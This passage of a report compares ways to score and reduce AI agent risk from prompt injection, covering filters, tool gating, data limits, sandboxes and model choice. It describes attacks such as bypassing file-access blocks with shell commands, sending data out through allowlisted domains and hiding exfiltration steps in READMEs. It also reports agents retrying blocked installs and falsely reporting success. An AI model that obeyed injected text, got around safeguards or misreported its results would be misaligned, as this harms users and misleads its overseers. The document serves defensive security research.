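- **Gradients.** The attack software calculates which small changes to the text would push the model towards the attacker's goal. This method was the least effective.
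- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model interacts with the defended system, sees its outputs and learns from them, over 32 sessions of five rounds each.
- **Search.** A language model proposes attacks, other models score them, and the software revises the most promising ones.

The researchers also ran an online competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund. The human attackers defeated all 12 defences.

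The main lesson Willison draws from the study is that fixed example attacks are nearly useless for testing a defence. An assessor who trusted the defences' original results would have lowered the taint grade even though a determined attacker was almost as likely to succeed as before. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on their email assistant.

Adaptive attacks work best when the attacker gets feedback, and some agents give more of it than others. Someone who hides instructions on a web page may never learn whether an agent read them. The inbox assistant replies to strangers, so an attacker can compare its replies and adjust the next email. A filter may therefore protect a web-browsing agent better than the inbox assistant, though these studies don't measure the difference.

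In the August 2026 evaluation of auto mode that Willison discusses, however, no injection succeeded. This is the best evidence so far that automated checks can resist injection. But auto mode also checks the agent's actions, so the result doesn't show what a filter on incoming text could do alone. The evaluation's 72 scenarios were probably also an easier test than 500 people competing for money. *The Attacker Moves Second* expresses hope that tougher testing will eventually lead to reliable defences. Willison, writing in 2025, didn't expect them soon.

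Even excluding all untrusted input removes only the harm that outsiders cause. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security staff, says that an agent may take a "rogue action" because of a prompt injection or its own faulty reasoning. An inbox assistant that reads only trusted mail can still send one customer's details to another by mistake.

### Cutting capability

A firm can remove a tool altogether, but then the agent can't use it for honest work either. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding dangerous tools until a task needs them and a trusted step has authorised their use. They call the method Risk-Aware Causal Gating. Each tool has a description of what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. Before every step, ordinary code does the following:

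1. It finds the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the user's goal.
2. It picks out the tools in that sequence that the agent could use next.
3. It hides any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorisation is missing.
4. If no tool is left, it shows the agent a trusted tool that can obtain the authorisation, for example by confirming a recipient. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for outside help.

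The cost of a sequence is:

cost = number of tools + λ × (number of medium-risk tools + 4 × number of high-risk tools)

The setting λ determines how strongly the system avoids dangerous tools. At the default of 2, a high-risk tool adds 8 points, so the system chooses a safe route even if it takes seven more steps. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the system never gives the agent the tool for sending mail. If the user asks for a reply, the system provides that tool once a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

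Iyer and Babu tested the method with 100 simulated tools. They first used a simple program instead of a language model. The program followed any injected instruction that named a tool visible to it, so it represents the worst possible agent.

| Tools the agent can see | Average number of risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the words of the request | 2.66 | 100% |
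| Those that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next useful tool, whatever its risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next useful tool, with risk-aware gating | 0.18 | 0% |

The effect of removing tools depends on whether they include the particular action that an attack needs. Matching tools to the request hid about 90% of the risky tools but stopped none of the attacks, because the tool that the attacker wanted was still available. This happened even though a capability score based on the number of tools would have fallen steeply. The last two methods differ by only 0.02 risky tools per step, but gating stopped all the attacks that still worked without it.

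They then tested both methods with seven language models: three Claude models, three of Amazon's Nova models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Each model faced 240 attacks per method. Under the method that ignores risk, every model called the dangerous tool in a quarter of the trials (a high-risk-call rate of 0.25). With gating, the rate was 0.00 for every model, and all seven still completed every task that required an authorised dangerous action.

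The zero is convincing but unsurprising, since a model can't call a tool that the software has taken away. The 0.25 is weak evidence about real attacks. Iyer and Babu wrote the 80 tasks themselves, and in 20 of them the risk-agnostic method showed the dangerous tool too early. The models called it essentially every time they could see it. Where the hosting service allowed it, the test software forced the models to choose a tool, so they may have called the dangerous one partly because they had few other options.

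Gating also depends on careful set-up. With λ at 0.5, it blocked half of the tasks that needed an authorised dangerous action. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge the authorisation, the attack success rate rose back to 25%.

A more serious problem for the inbox assistant is that gating controls which tools the agent may use but not how it uses them. In the test, reading an email is one of the steps that can confirm a recipient. Once the assistant has read a stranger's message and is able to reply, that message could still change what the reply says or where it goes. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent bad inputs to an authorised tool. Gating would protect the firm while the assistant sorts or summarises mail, but much less while it answers mail.

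*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the tools visible and checks each call before it runs. The check covers the action's target, its likely effect, the source that prompted it and whether the user's task justifies it. On a benchmark with 91 attacks, AIRGuard cut the number that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33 to 5 (36.3% to 5.5%). In a separate test, putting the same policy in the model's prompt, without code to enforce it, helped only modestly.

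The AIRGuard results also show that defences can keep an agent from finishing legitimate work. On another benchmark, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 76% of harmless tasks under AIRGuard, compared with 52% and 42% under two other defences. The agent might have failed at some of the remaining 24% even without AIRGuard.

### Cutting sensitivity

The rationale for restricting data access is that an attacker can't steal records that the agent can't open. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains why controls on outgoing messages aren't a substitute, using the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. Approval limits what leaves in those replies, but the agent has already read the records and could disclose them through another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises firms to limit both data access and outgoing actions,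 with short-lived credentials that cover only the task at hand. Google likewise recommends giving each agent its own identity with access only to what it needs. Neither guide measures how much harm these limits prevent, so the evidence here is weaker than for capability.

Suppose the inbox firm replaces its customer-record tool with one that opens only the record of the person whose email the assistant is answering. A customer can still find out where her order is, but the stranger who asks for the ten largest customers' details gets nothing. The new tool removes most of what an attacker could take. The assistant still handles ordinary personal data, though, so its sensitivity grade stays at 2 and the totals in the table of cuts don't change. Data Gravity, the sensitivity dimension of the Skill Agentic Risk Score, wouldn't change either, because it grades the kind of data and not the number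 of records.

A firm can also make the data less valuable to a thief. Willison recommends that any passwords or keys a coding agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. The agent may still leak a key, but whoever gets it can spend only up to the limit.

An assistant with too little data might make new mistakes. If it can't look up an order, for example, it may guess when the order will arrive. The firm should check for this before counting the whole cut as a gain, although the risk is only plausible and none of these sources tests it.

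### When another tool does the same job

Reducing one factor achieves little if the agent or the attacker can get the same result another way. Willison's notes include several working attacks of this kind. In November 2025, PromptArmor, a security company, attacked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, with instructions hidden in a web page. By default, Antigravity's file-reading tools refused to open files on a project's ignore list, including one that held cloud passwords. The model got around this by running a system command that printed the file. Antigravity's browser could visit only approved websites, but the sites approved by default included one where anyone can record incoming requests, so the attacker could collect the passwords there.

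Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, had a similar weakness in January 2026. It could send data only to a short list of domains, including Anthropic's. PromptArmor's hidden instructions supplied the attacker's Anthropic account key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. In an earlier attack on Salesforce's agent, researchers registered an expired domain that was still on its trusted list and received the stolen data there.

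Agents can also keep trying after an action is blocked. Hossain and colleagues installed a published skill described as an update checker and asked the agent a routine question about software versions. The agent tried to install an unrelated trading program, failed because it lacked administrator rights, and kept trying for another seven minutes. Hossain and colleagues say that only incidental limits of the test machine prevented harm, and that the attempts would have succeeded on a machine that grants administrator rights without a password.

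These cases are good evidence that substitution happens, but not of how often. Its effect on expected harm depends on how well the attacker's alternative works. In the earlier invented example, one attack in 200 succeeded and the expected loss was $200 per hostile email. Suppose the firm stops the assistant from emailing strangers but forgets that it can also send them calendar invitations. If one attack in 250 succeeds through invitations, the expected loss is still $160. The firm would do better to control where data can go, whichever tool sends it. OpenAI similarly advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

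### When approval becomes routine

Human approval is supposed to limit capability because the agent can't complete an action alone. Its value depends on how often people refuse bad requests. If the inbox firm's staff refused only 13.6% of them, like the developers in the study that Willison reports, approval would reduce the expected loss from $200 per hostile email to about $173. But an assessor who lowered the capability grade from 3 to 1 because of the approval step would cut the product from 18 to 6. An automated check that blocked 89% of bad requests, Anthropic's estimate for auto mode, would reduce the expected loss to $22.

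The study is strong evidence that approval often fails, at least for coding, but weaker evidence that fatigue is the reason. The reported figure comes from one dangerous request partway through each session, and the study has no comparison with people who had seen few or no requests. Fatigue is a natural explanation, and Willison considers confirmation fatigue real, but the developers may have misunderstood the command.

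OpenAI suggests showing reviewers what an action would do, which resource it would affect and where any data would go, instead of just the name of a familiar service. It also warns that people can turn to less governed tools when controls make legitimate work difficult. An employee who tires of approving the assistant's replies might forward her mail to a personal chatbot, where the firm has no controls. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happens.

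### When a safer score leads to wider permissions

A lower score can lead a firm to drop safeguards that were limiting harm. Under KYA, if an agent scores 64 and its owner removes a tool worth 8 points, the score falls to 56 and the agent gets standard monitoring instead of extra review. Expected harm rises if the extra review was preventing more damage than the tool could have caused.

A firm may also respond to good results by giving the agent more to do. Suppose a new filter reduces the share of hostile emails that succeed against the inbox assistant from one in 200 to one in 800. Reassured, the firm lets the assistant issue refunds, which raises the loss from each success from $40,000 to $200,000. The expected loss per hostile email is now $250, up from $200 before the filter.

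OpenAI's guide says teams can consider expanding an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that its limits work, provided someone approves the new authority. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans from August 14, 2026, based on its test results. That change reduces human oversight, but it may well have made users safer, because people had refused so few dangerous commands. Neither example shows that a better score has led to more harm, and none of the studies here measures how often that happens.

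Permissions can also widen without any decision by the firm. OpenAI warns that an update may allow a read-only connector to change data. A firm that scored the connector only once would still be relying on the old score. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the person responsible has reviewed them.

A high estimate of an action's risk can make AIRGuard stricter, but a low estimate can't permit an action that the user's task and the firm's policy don't already allow. Qin and colleagues call this enforcement "monotone in authority". A firm could treat its agents' scores the same way. A high score would trigger more review, but giving an agent any new power would require a separate decision and a fresh score.

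## Does taint matter more than capability?

A firm with limited time has to decide whether to work first on the text its agents read or on what they can do. Published scores differ on this. The Skill Agentic Risk Score gives its nearest equivalent of taint the joint highest weight, while OWASP's formula and Fernandez's protocol have no term for it. Part of the disagreement is over what "matters more" means. It can mean that a factor accounts for more of the expected loss, or that it is easier to reduce reliably without spoiling the agent's work. The case for taint rests mostly on the first meaning, and the case for capability mostly on the second.

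### The case for putting taint first

Prompt injection requires text that an attacker has influenced, however powerful the agent's tools are. Removing this taint therefore protects every tool at once, including any the firm adds later. A firm that limits capability instead has to find every route by which its agent could do damage, and attackers have often extracted data by routes that developers overlooked. They can't use those routes if no hostile text reaches the agent.

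Limits on capability also tend to block legitimate actions. Fernandez's protocol, for example, blocked a harmless transfer along with an attacker's. A system that tracks whose text led to a request can leave powerful tools available for legitimate work.

An agent can cause damage without powerful tools. Suppose an assistant can only read mail and write to its user. A stranger could still get it to report, falsely, that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the user might then pay the stranger.

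### The case for putting capability first

The inbox assistant's job is to read mail from strangers, so the firm can't block their mail without losing much of the benefit. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list other content that an outsider may control, including web pages, PDFs, support tickets and code repositories. Attackers may also tamper with a tool's description, the agent's memory or the data that developers use to adapt the model. Screening mail addresses only one of these routes, and filters often fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

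Permissions are easier to enforce because ordinary code can check them regardless of how untrusted input has affected the model. They also limit the harm from the agent's own errors, which screening incoming mail for attacks won't prevent.

Attackers' persistence is a further reason to limit the damage. Hofer, Fischer and Baader, in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, build this into a score that they developed at Snyk. For each thing an attacker might want an agent to do, they calculate:

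risk = 1000 × min(2.5 × attack success rate, 1) × impact / 9

Impact runs from 0 to 9 and depends mainly on what the agent can reach. The likelihood term stops rising once attacks succeed 40% of the time, since an attacker who can retry needs only one success. If an attack works 80% of the time, a filter that halves this rate leaves the score unchanged, while halving the impact halves the score. Below 40%, halving either one halves the score. The 40% threshold is a judgement by Hofer and colleagues, so the formula states the argument but does not prove it.

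Injection requires hostile text, but most of the harm it causes also requires a harmful action, so removing either one would prevent that harm. Whether to focus on taint or capability therefore depends on how close the firm can come to eliminating each one, how much harm would remain, and how much legitimate work the firm would have to give up.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that attackers succeed in two injections over 1,000 sessions of the inbox assistant. Each costs the firm $50,000 in leaked customer records and $10,000 in mail wrongly sent in its name. The assistant also sends one bad email through its own error, which costs another $10,000. These figures are invented. The expected loss is:

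2 × ($50,000 + $10,000) + $10,000 = $130,000

The table shows the effect of each change on its own.

| Change | Loss from injections | Loss from the assistant's own error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $10,000 | $130,000 |
| A filter stops half of the injections | $60,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| The assistant can't open customer records | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| The assistant reads no untrusted mail | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
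| The assistant can't send mail | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Removing the assistant's ability to send mail prevents the most loss because every loss in this example passes through the mail tool. But excluding untrusted mail prevents 92% of the loss, and the remaining $10,000 comes from the assistant's own error. A filter prevents much less because it removes only part of the taint. It would have to stop five in six injections to prevent as much loss as removing access to the records, and even a perfect filter would leave the $10,000.

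### Assumptions that reverse the order

The gap between the two best options is small, so modest changes to the example can make removing taint the best option. Suppose the assistant can also edit customer records, and each successful injection does another $8,000 of damage through those edits. The firm then loses $16,000 if it removes the mail tool and $10,000 if it removes untrusted mail. The losses are equal when the extra damage is $5,000 per injection.

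An overlooked route has a similar effect. If the firm removes the mail tool but more than a twelfth of the injection loss can still occur through calendar invitations, excluding untrusted mail is the better choice. In the earlier example, invitations worked 80% as often as email, so $96,000 of the injection loss would remain.

The firm might also choose a weak limit on capability, such as keeping the mail tool and relying on staff approval. At the 13.6% refusal rate that Willison reported, the loss falls only to about $112,000, which is worse than the $70,000 left by a filter that stops half of the injections. This comparison reflects the quality of the two controls more than the importance of taint and capability.

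The table also leaves out the value of the assistant's work. The $10,000 gap comes to $10 per session. If losing the power to send would cost the firm over $10 more per session than losing strangers' mail, excluding that mail is better overall. This could easily be true of a firm that hears mostly from regular customers, since it would lose only a few replies by excluding strangers' mail but all of them by removing the power to send.

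More frequent errors make cutting taint less effective. With three errors per 1,000 sessions instead of one, excluding untrusted mail leaves a loss of $30,000, while removing the power to send still leaves no loss. If each error sends one customer's record to another customer, removing access to the records also prevents the errors. The only remaining loss is the $20,000 from wrongful mail caused by injections, so cutting sensitivity would beat cutting taint.

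### How often agents follow other people's text

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured what happens when only an agent's surroundings change. They started with 618 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of nine apps, including email, shopping and the payment service Venmo. For each task, they built a clean version, versions with one added hazard, and a version with all the hazards that suited the task. Sixteen models carried out 202,290 runs in total.

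In one task, the user wants to change her Venmo password to one she has chosen. Three of the hazards are messages from other people:

- **Authority:** someone close to the user emails to suggest a different password. The agent fails if it obeys him instead of her.
- **Injection:** an email that imitates Venmo asks for the new password in reply. The agent fails if it takes the action.
- **Boundary:** a friend asks for the new password by text message, which would mean using a phone app that the task doesn't require. The agent fails if it tries to make a change in that app.

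The fourth hazard is an error message that doesn't show whether an action took effect. The table covers runs with all the hazards present.

| Hazard | Runs in which the agent read the message | Failures when it did | Failures when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 74.2% | 47.6% | 7.1% |
| Injection | 53.4% | 20.4% | 0.2% |
| Boundary | 59.9% | 25.3% | 4.7% |

The injection failure was about 100 times as common when the agent had read the hostile message, as expected if taint matters. The authority and boundary failures were only about seven and five times as common, because an agent may pay the wrong person or write to the wrong app even without a hostile message.

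Agents weren't randomly assigned to read the messages, so other differences between the runs could explain part of these gaps. The comparison with clean tasks doesn't have this problem. Agents tried to make changes in an app outside the task in 0.5% of clean runs and in 24.5% of runs that added only the boundary message.

The authority result needs more caution. In nearly all the scenarios, the user tells the agent to read her messages first, for example by saying "I may have emails about this." An agent might reasonably conclude that it should follow a correction from someone close to her, although its standing instructions were to do only what she explicitly asked. The effect of injected text also depends heavily on the setting. It made agents fail 3.6% of the tasks they had passed in the clean version when it came by email, but 24.3% when it came by text message.

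Even so, the authority result matters for deciding which text to treat as tainted. Unauthorised requests from people the user knew made agents fail 42.2% of the tasks they had previously passed, compared with 9.7% for injections. A firm that treated text as tainted only if it came from strangers or was suspiciously worded would miss the larger problem.

Lia and Dipta kept the tools the same and let the agent reach every app, so their experiment can't show whether cutting capability would have helped more, but the failures give some indication. If software had offered the agent only the apps that each task needed, no boundary request could have succeeded, whatever the agent had read. That limit would not stop the agent from setting the wrong password, because setting the right one uses the same Venmo function. The only difference is whose words the agent followed, so the firm needs to track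 where the request came from or have the user confirm the change.

### When a sandbox stops an obedient agent

Some agents have to follow text that outsiders write. For instance, when developers use an agent to install software, it follows the instructions in the project's README file. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 500 real README files and added instructions to send a private file to an outside server. Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, sent the file in up to 85% of trials. That model is old by 2026 standards, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

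Kao and colleagues also compared four agent systems. All four tried to carry out the planted instructions, but only Anthropic's completed the theft. Another, OpenDevin, found the right file and issued a correct command to copy it to the attacker's server. The command failed because OpenDevin's sandbox blocks outgoing traffic.

They describe this as "a capability gap, not a security gap", and warn that an agent so easy to persuade becomes dangerous as soon as someone loosens the sandbox. That's a fair warning, but no data leaks if the file never leaves the machine. In the calculation, OpenDevin had a high injection rate and zero loss from this attack. The four systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sandboxes in general, but OpenDevin's log records what stopped the attack in its case.

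Taint was much harder to control. Fifteen people reviewed three of the files each, and none recognised the planted instructions as suspicious, although Kao and colleagues had asked them to check for clarity, not security. Kao and colleagues suggest letting agents follow only one level of links from a README file. But in their own trials, the agent uploaded the private file in six of seven trials when the instruction was in the README itself, in all seven when it was one link away, and in three of seven when it was four links away. The proposed limit would still allow the two most effective of these placements.

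The attack's success also depended on the action the attacker wanted. With the instruction in the README itself, the agent uploaded the file in six of seven trials but emailed it in one of seven. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky. Seven trials per action is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, an agent's tools affect both an attack's chance of success and the damage it does. An assessor would then be wrong to score likelihood from taint and loss from capability as if the two scores were independent.

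### Carrying labels from step to step

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which several agents divide up a job. One agent might fetch a password, another rewrite it as part of a report, and a third email the report to an outsider. Each step may look harmless to the agent that performs it. SafeFlow labels risky data and actions, carries the labels from one agent to the next, and holds back any irreversible action until a final check has examined the whole path.

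Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the completion rate for benign tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. Dai and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing the stage that plans the work and propagates the labels raised attack success more than any other removal on every benchmark, because the final check still covered individual actions but no longer had labels connecting them to earlier data. In a milder version of this test, only three of the seven kinds of label passed between agents, and attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time.

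This result is good evidence for following the path from data to action, but it gives little reason to rank either end of that path above the other. Dai and colleagues call their labels "taints", but they use the word for more than tracking untrusted text. Two of the seven labels mark sensitive data, four mark dangerous actions, and only one marks attempts to override the system's instructions. Some of the benchmark tasks begin with a harmful request from the user, so they involve no outsider's text. The final check also works by blocking actions, which is itself a limit on capability.

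None of these three studies varies taint, sensitivity and capability independently. Lia and Dipta changed the text and kept the tools and data fixed. Kao and colleagues compared complete agent systems, and Dai and colleagues removed parts of a defence. An experiment could separate the factors by running the inbox assistant in eight versions, one for every combination of hostile mail, real customer records and the power to send, with the same model and tasks. If serious harm requires all three factors, nearly all the loss should occur in the version that has all three. Losses in the four versions without hostile mail would measure the assistant's own errors, which the case for capability relies on.

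### Harm without injected text

The error hazard in Lia and Dipta's experiment gives some idea of how often such mistakes happen. In this hazard, an app reports a failure without showing whether the agent's action took effect, so the safe response is to check before trying again. In one task, the agent had to pay $200 to each of eight coworkers, and the first payment went through despite the error message. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 checked its payments and moved on to the next person. In another, it paid the first coworker twice, which emptied the user's Venmo balance, and it charged the last payment to her card. AppWorld's automatic test passed both attempts because everyone on the list had received a payment of the right amount.

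Agents mishandled the error in about half of the runs that contained only this hazard. In 41% of those cases the repeated action took effect twice, and in 51% the app refused the repeat. A simple check in the receiving software therefore stopped more of these mistakes than got through, without making the agent any more careful.

Even in clean tasks, with no planted messages or errors, agents caused an irreversible effect outside the task's scope in 1.5% of runs, or 15 per 1,000. The calculation for the inbox assistant allowed for only one costly error per 1,000 sessions. AppWorld's tasks differ from a firm's mail, and many of these effects might cost little. But at $1,000 each, 15 would cost $15,000, more than the $10,000 in the example. Users may also be slow to find out, because agents reported success in 81% of failed clean runs, averaged across the models.

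In 2026, agents under test also reached real systems without being prompted by an attacker's text. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated one such case in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Hofer and colleagues mostly leave out harm that involves no attacker, though they plan to add it. For now, an agent could score low on their scale and still make harmful mistakes.

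### Do abler models resist injection better?

If better models stopped falling for hostile text, a firm could worry less about both taint and capability. The best evidence comes from a public contest organised by the security company Gray Swan AI. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack succeeded if the agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, showed no sign of it in its reply to the user. All 13 models failed at least some of the time.

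| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success across 13 models with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak correlation of −0.31. With so few models, this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Among the three Claude models, the more capable ones resisted attacks better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, and attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance more than its capability does.

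The differences between models are still large enough to matter. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need about eight attempts for an even chance of success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 139 against Claude Opus 4.5. But the odds depend on the scenario. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini in all 37. The contest gave attackers more information than usual by letting them see the conversation before writing their text. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any separate filters, which might have stopped some attacks.

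Lia and Dipta tested newer models. For runs with all the hazards, they report resistance to injected text separately from resistance to people with no authority over the task.

| Model | Clean tasks passed | Followed the injection after reading it | Obeyed the authority message after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 0% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 17% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4% | 3% | 44% |
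| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 19% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 1% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.8% | 30% | 43% |
| GLM-5 | 65.6% | 33% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 39.8% | 16% | 31% |

The three models that almost never followed an injection are all among the most capable. Across all 16 models, those that passed more clean tasks tended to follow a smaller share of the injections they read (a correlation of about −0.6). But GPT-5.6 Sol followed injections nearly six times as often as Claude Opus 5, even though the two passed almost the same share of clean tasks. That difference fits Dziemian and colleagues' view that training matters more than general ability.

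More able models also read more of the planted messages, probably because they search more thoroughly. The correlation between ability and the chance of reading a planted message was 0.95. This exposure may offset some of their better resistance to injection, which would help explain why Lia and Dipta found no clear link between ability and the share of tasks lost to injection. More able models lost a larger share of their tasks to authority and boundary requests, and a smaller share to ambiguous errors. As models improve, mistakes over ambiguous errors may become a weaker reason for limiting capability, while plausible requests from the wrong person may become a stronger reason for tracking who wrote what.

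A single score for a model can hide these differences. On August 16, 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest risk score of the five OpenAI models that Hofer and colleagues compared, at 83 out of 1,000. But it had one of the highest rates of following injections in Lia and Dipta's tests. Both results can be right, because Hofer and colleagues used different attacks and also counted problems such as biased answers and insecure code.

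For the inbox assistant, the choice of model could matter as much as some changes to its permissions. GLM-5 followed the injected text in 15.7% of all runs with the injection hazard, and Claude Opus 5 in 1.8%. If switching to Opus 5 reduced the firm's successful injections in the same proportion, the expected loss would fall from $130,000 to about $24,000, slightly less than the $30,000 that remains after removing access to customer records. The switch might not help against a message that appears to come from a colleague, since Opus 5 obeyed the authority message in 42.3% of runs and GLM-5 in 36.4%.

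## Do the scores predict harm?

Multiplying the grades gives the inbox assistant a score of 18 and the ordering agent a score of 8. The firm wants to know whether the assistant will cause more harm. If the score is valid, agents with higher scores should cause larger losses. When single actions are scored, harmful ones should score higher than harmless ones. Different people or models should also give the same agent similar scores, since otherwise the ranking depends on who did the scoring.

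A company could test directly whether the scores predict harm by scoring several hundred agents, recording each one's losses for a year, and checking whether agents with higher scores lost more. No one seems to have published such a test. Researchers have instead compared scores with other judgements of the same software, or counted the attacks that get past a scorer.

### Arithmetic with ordinal grades

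The grades from 0 to 3 are ordinal, so only their order is meaningful. An agent that anyone can write to (taint 3) is more exposed than one that only trusted colleagues can write to (taint 1), but not necessarily three times as exposed, and the difference could be a hundredfold. Adding or multiplying the grades nevertheless treats them as measured quantities.

Suppose the firm has two more assistants, and both can only look things up in internal systems. One reads messages from anyone and has access to routine internal notes, so its grades are 3, 1, 1. The other reads mail from a fixed list of suppliers and holds ordinary personal data, so its grades are 2, 2, 1.

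| Numbers for the four grades | Product for 3, 1, 1 | Product for 2, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 3, 10 | 10 | 9 |

Both numberings keep the grades in order, and the lower one is reasonable if the top grade is much worse than the grade below it. But the choice of numbering changes which assistant is scored as riskier.

Sums have the same problem. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's tool calls into four levels of risk and numbers those levels in two ways, for different parts of its system.

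| | Base cost | Backup score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.40 |
| High | 6 | 0.70 |
| Critical | 12 | 0.90 |
| **One critical call plus one low call** | **12.5** | **1.05** |
| **Two high calls** | **12** | **1.40** |

With the first set of numbers, the critical call and the low call together score as worse than two high calls, but with the second set they score as better. This shows how much a total can depend on numbers that someone chose for convenience. It isn't a mistake in Pan and colleagues' method, because they don't add up the backup scores.

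Some rankings don't depend on the numbers assigned to the grades. The inbox assistant (3, 2, 3) has grades at least as high as the ordering agent's (2, 2, 2) on every factor, so no monotone formula can rank it lower. The payroll agent (0, 3, 3) has a lower taint grade than the inbox assistant but a higher sensitivity grade, so their order depends on the numbers. A firm could check whether a close ranking depends on the numbers before relying on it.

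The numbers would be more meaningful if they were based on measured attack rates and losses. OWASP hopes to use such measurements to adjust its provisional multiplier for strong defences.

### Exposure scores for 6,309 skills

The largest set of scores comes from Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*. They scanned 6,309 agent skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. A language model read every file in each skill and produced two separate results:

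- **Exposure**, from 0 to 10, measures how far the skill's capabilities reach, with more points for features such as autonomy and memory.
- **The threat verdict** is benign, suspicious or malicious, depending on the evidence that the skill's author meant harm.

| Exposure | Benign | Suspicious or malicious | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 2.2% |
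| High | 745 | 127 | 14.6% |
| Critical | 561 | 188 | 25.1% |

Of the 1,621 skills that scored 7 or more (the high and critical bands), 315 had a suspicious or malicious verdict and 1,306 were benign. If exposure were meant to detect malice, about four in five of the skills flagged at that level would be false positives.

But a skill can have high exposure without being malicious. An honest developer's skill for deploying software may need to run commands, read passwords and connect to outside servers, and an attacker who takes control of an agent with this skill can do a lot of damage. The 1,306 benign skills are therefore not errors in the exposure score. A malicious author can also cause harm with a skill that has few capabilities.

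They also don't seem to be mostly malicious skills that the scanner missed. Reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats. This means, with 95% confidence, that less than about 2.1% of the benign skills are missed threats, which could still be as many as 125 skills.

The share of flagged skills rises with each band, which is mildly encouraging. A randomly chosen flagged skill is in a higher band than a randomly chosen benign one about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Much of that comes from separating skills that can take actions from skills that are only written advice. Without the low band, the figure falls to 73%.

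We can't tell from this evidence whether exposure predicts harm, because nobody followed the skills after users installed them. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of them in a sandbox, and in three runs they saw attempts to send data out that they classed as theft. But one short run tests only a few of the things a skill might do, so the low number is weak evidence about harm in ordinary use. They also had no outside labels to check the scanner against, and three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, the company that built it.

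### Agreement between raters

When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, 84% of the threat verdicts stayed the same. Most of the verdicts that changed were for skills near the line between suspicious and malicious. This measures one scanner's consistency, which is easier to achieve than agreement between two independent raters. They give no equivalent figure for the exposure score.

Agreement between different methods can be much lower. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, a language model and a rule-based scanner barely agreed on which capabilities to label a skill with. Errors in these labels carry through to any score that uses them, even if the weights are carefully chosen.

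Pandey and colleagues also compared what their system flagged by reading a skill with what it flagged by running it. Of the 336 skills that at least one method flagged for threats, both flagged only 11. For risky capabilities, both flagged 978 of 3,339. Some disagreement is reasonable, since a short run may not reach all of the code and some behaviour is hard to see in the text. But a firm that used only one method would get a very different list of skills depending on which it chose.

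High agreement wouldn't be enough either. A fixed formula gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

### Error rates that measure something else

Scores for single actions are easier to test, because a researcher can label each action as harmful or harmless. Pan and colleagues designed such a score to catch tail risk, meaning outcomes that are rare but very costly. Before an agent acts, their system, TAS, does the following:

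1. It generates 200 possible results of the action and estimates the cost of each.
2. It averages roughly the worst 5%, giving the costliest results the most weight.
3. It compares this average with what remains of a risk budget, which starts at 20 and shrinks with each risky step.
4. If the action would exceed the budget, it rejects the action and has the agent try another.

Suppose that of an action's 200 possible results, 190 have a loss of 0.1 each and ten have a loss of 30. The average loss is about 1.6, so a limit on the average would allow the action. The worst 5% of results average 30, well above 20, so TAS would reject it.

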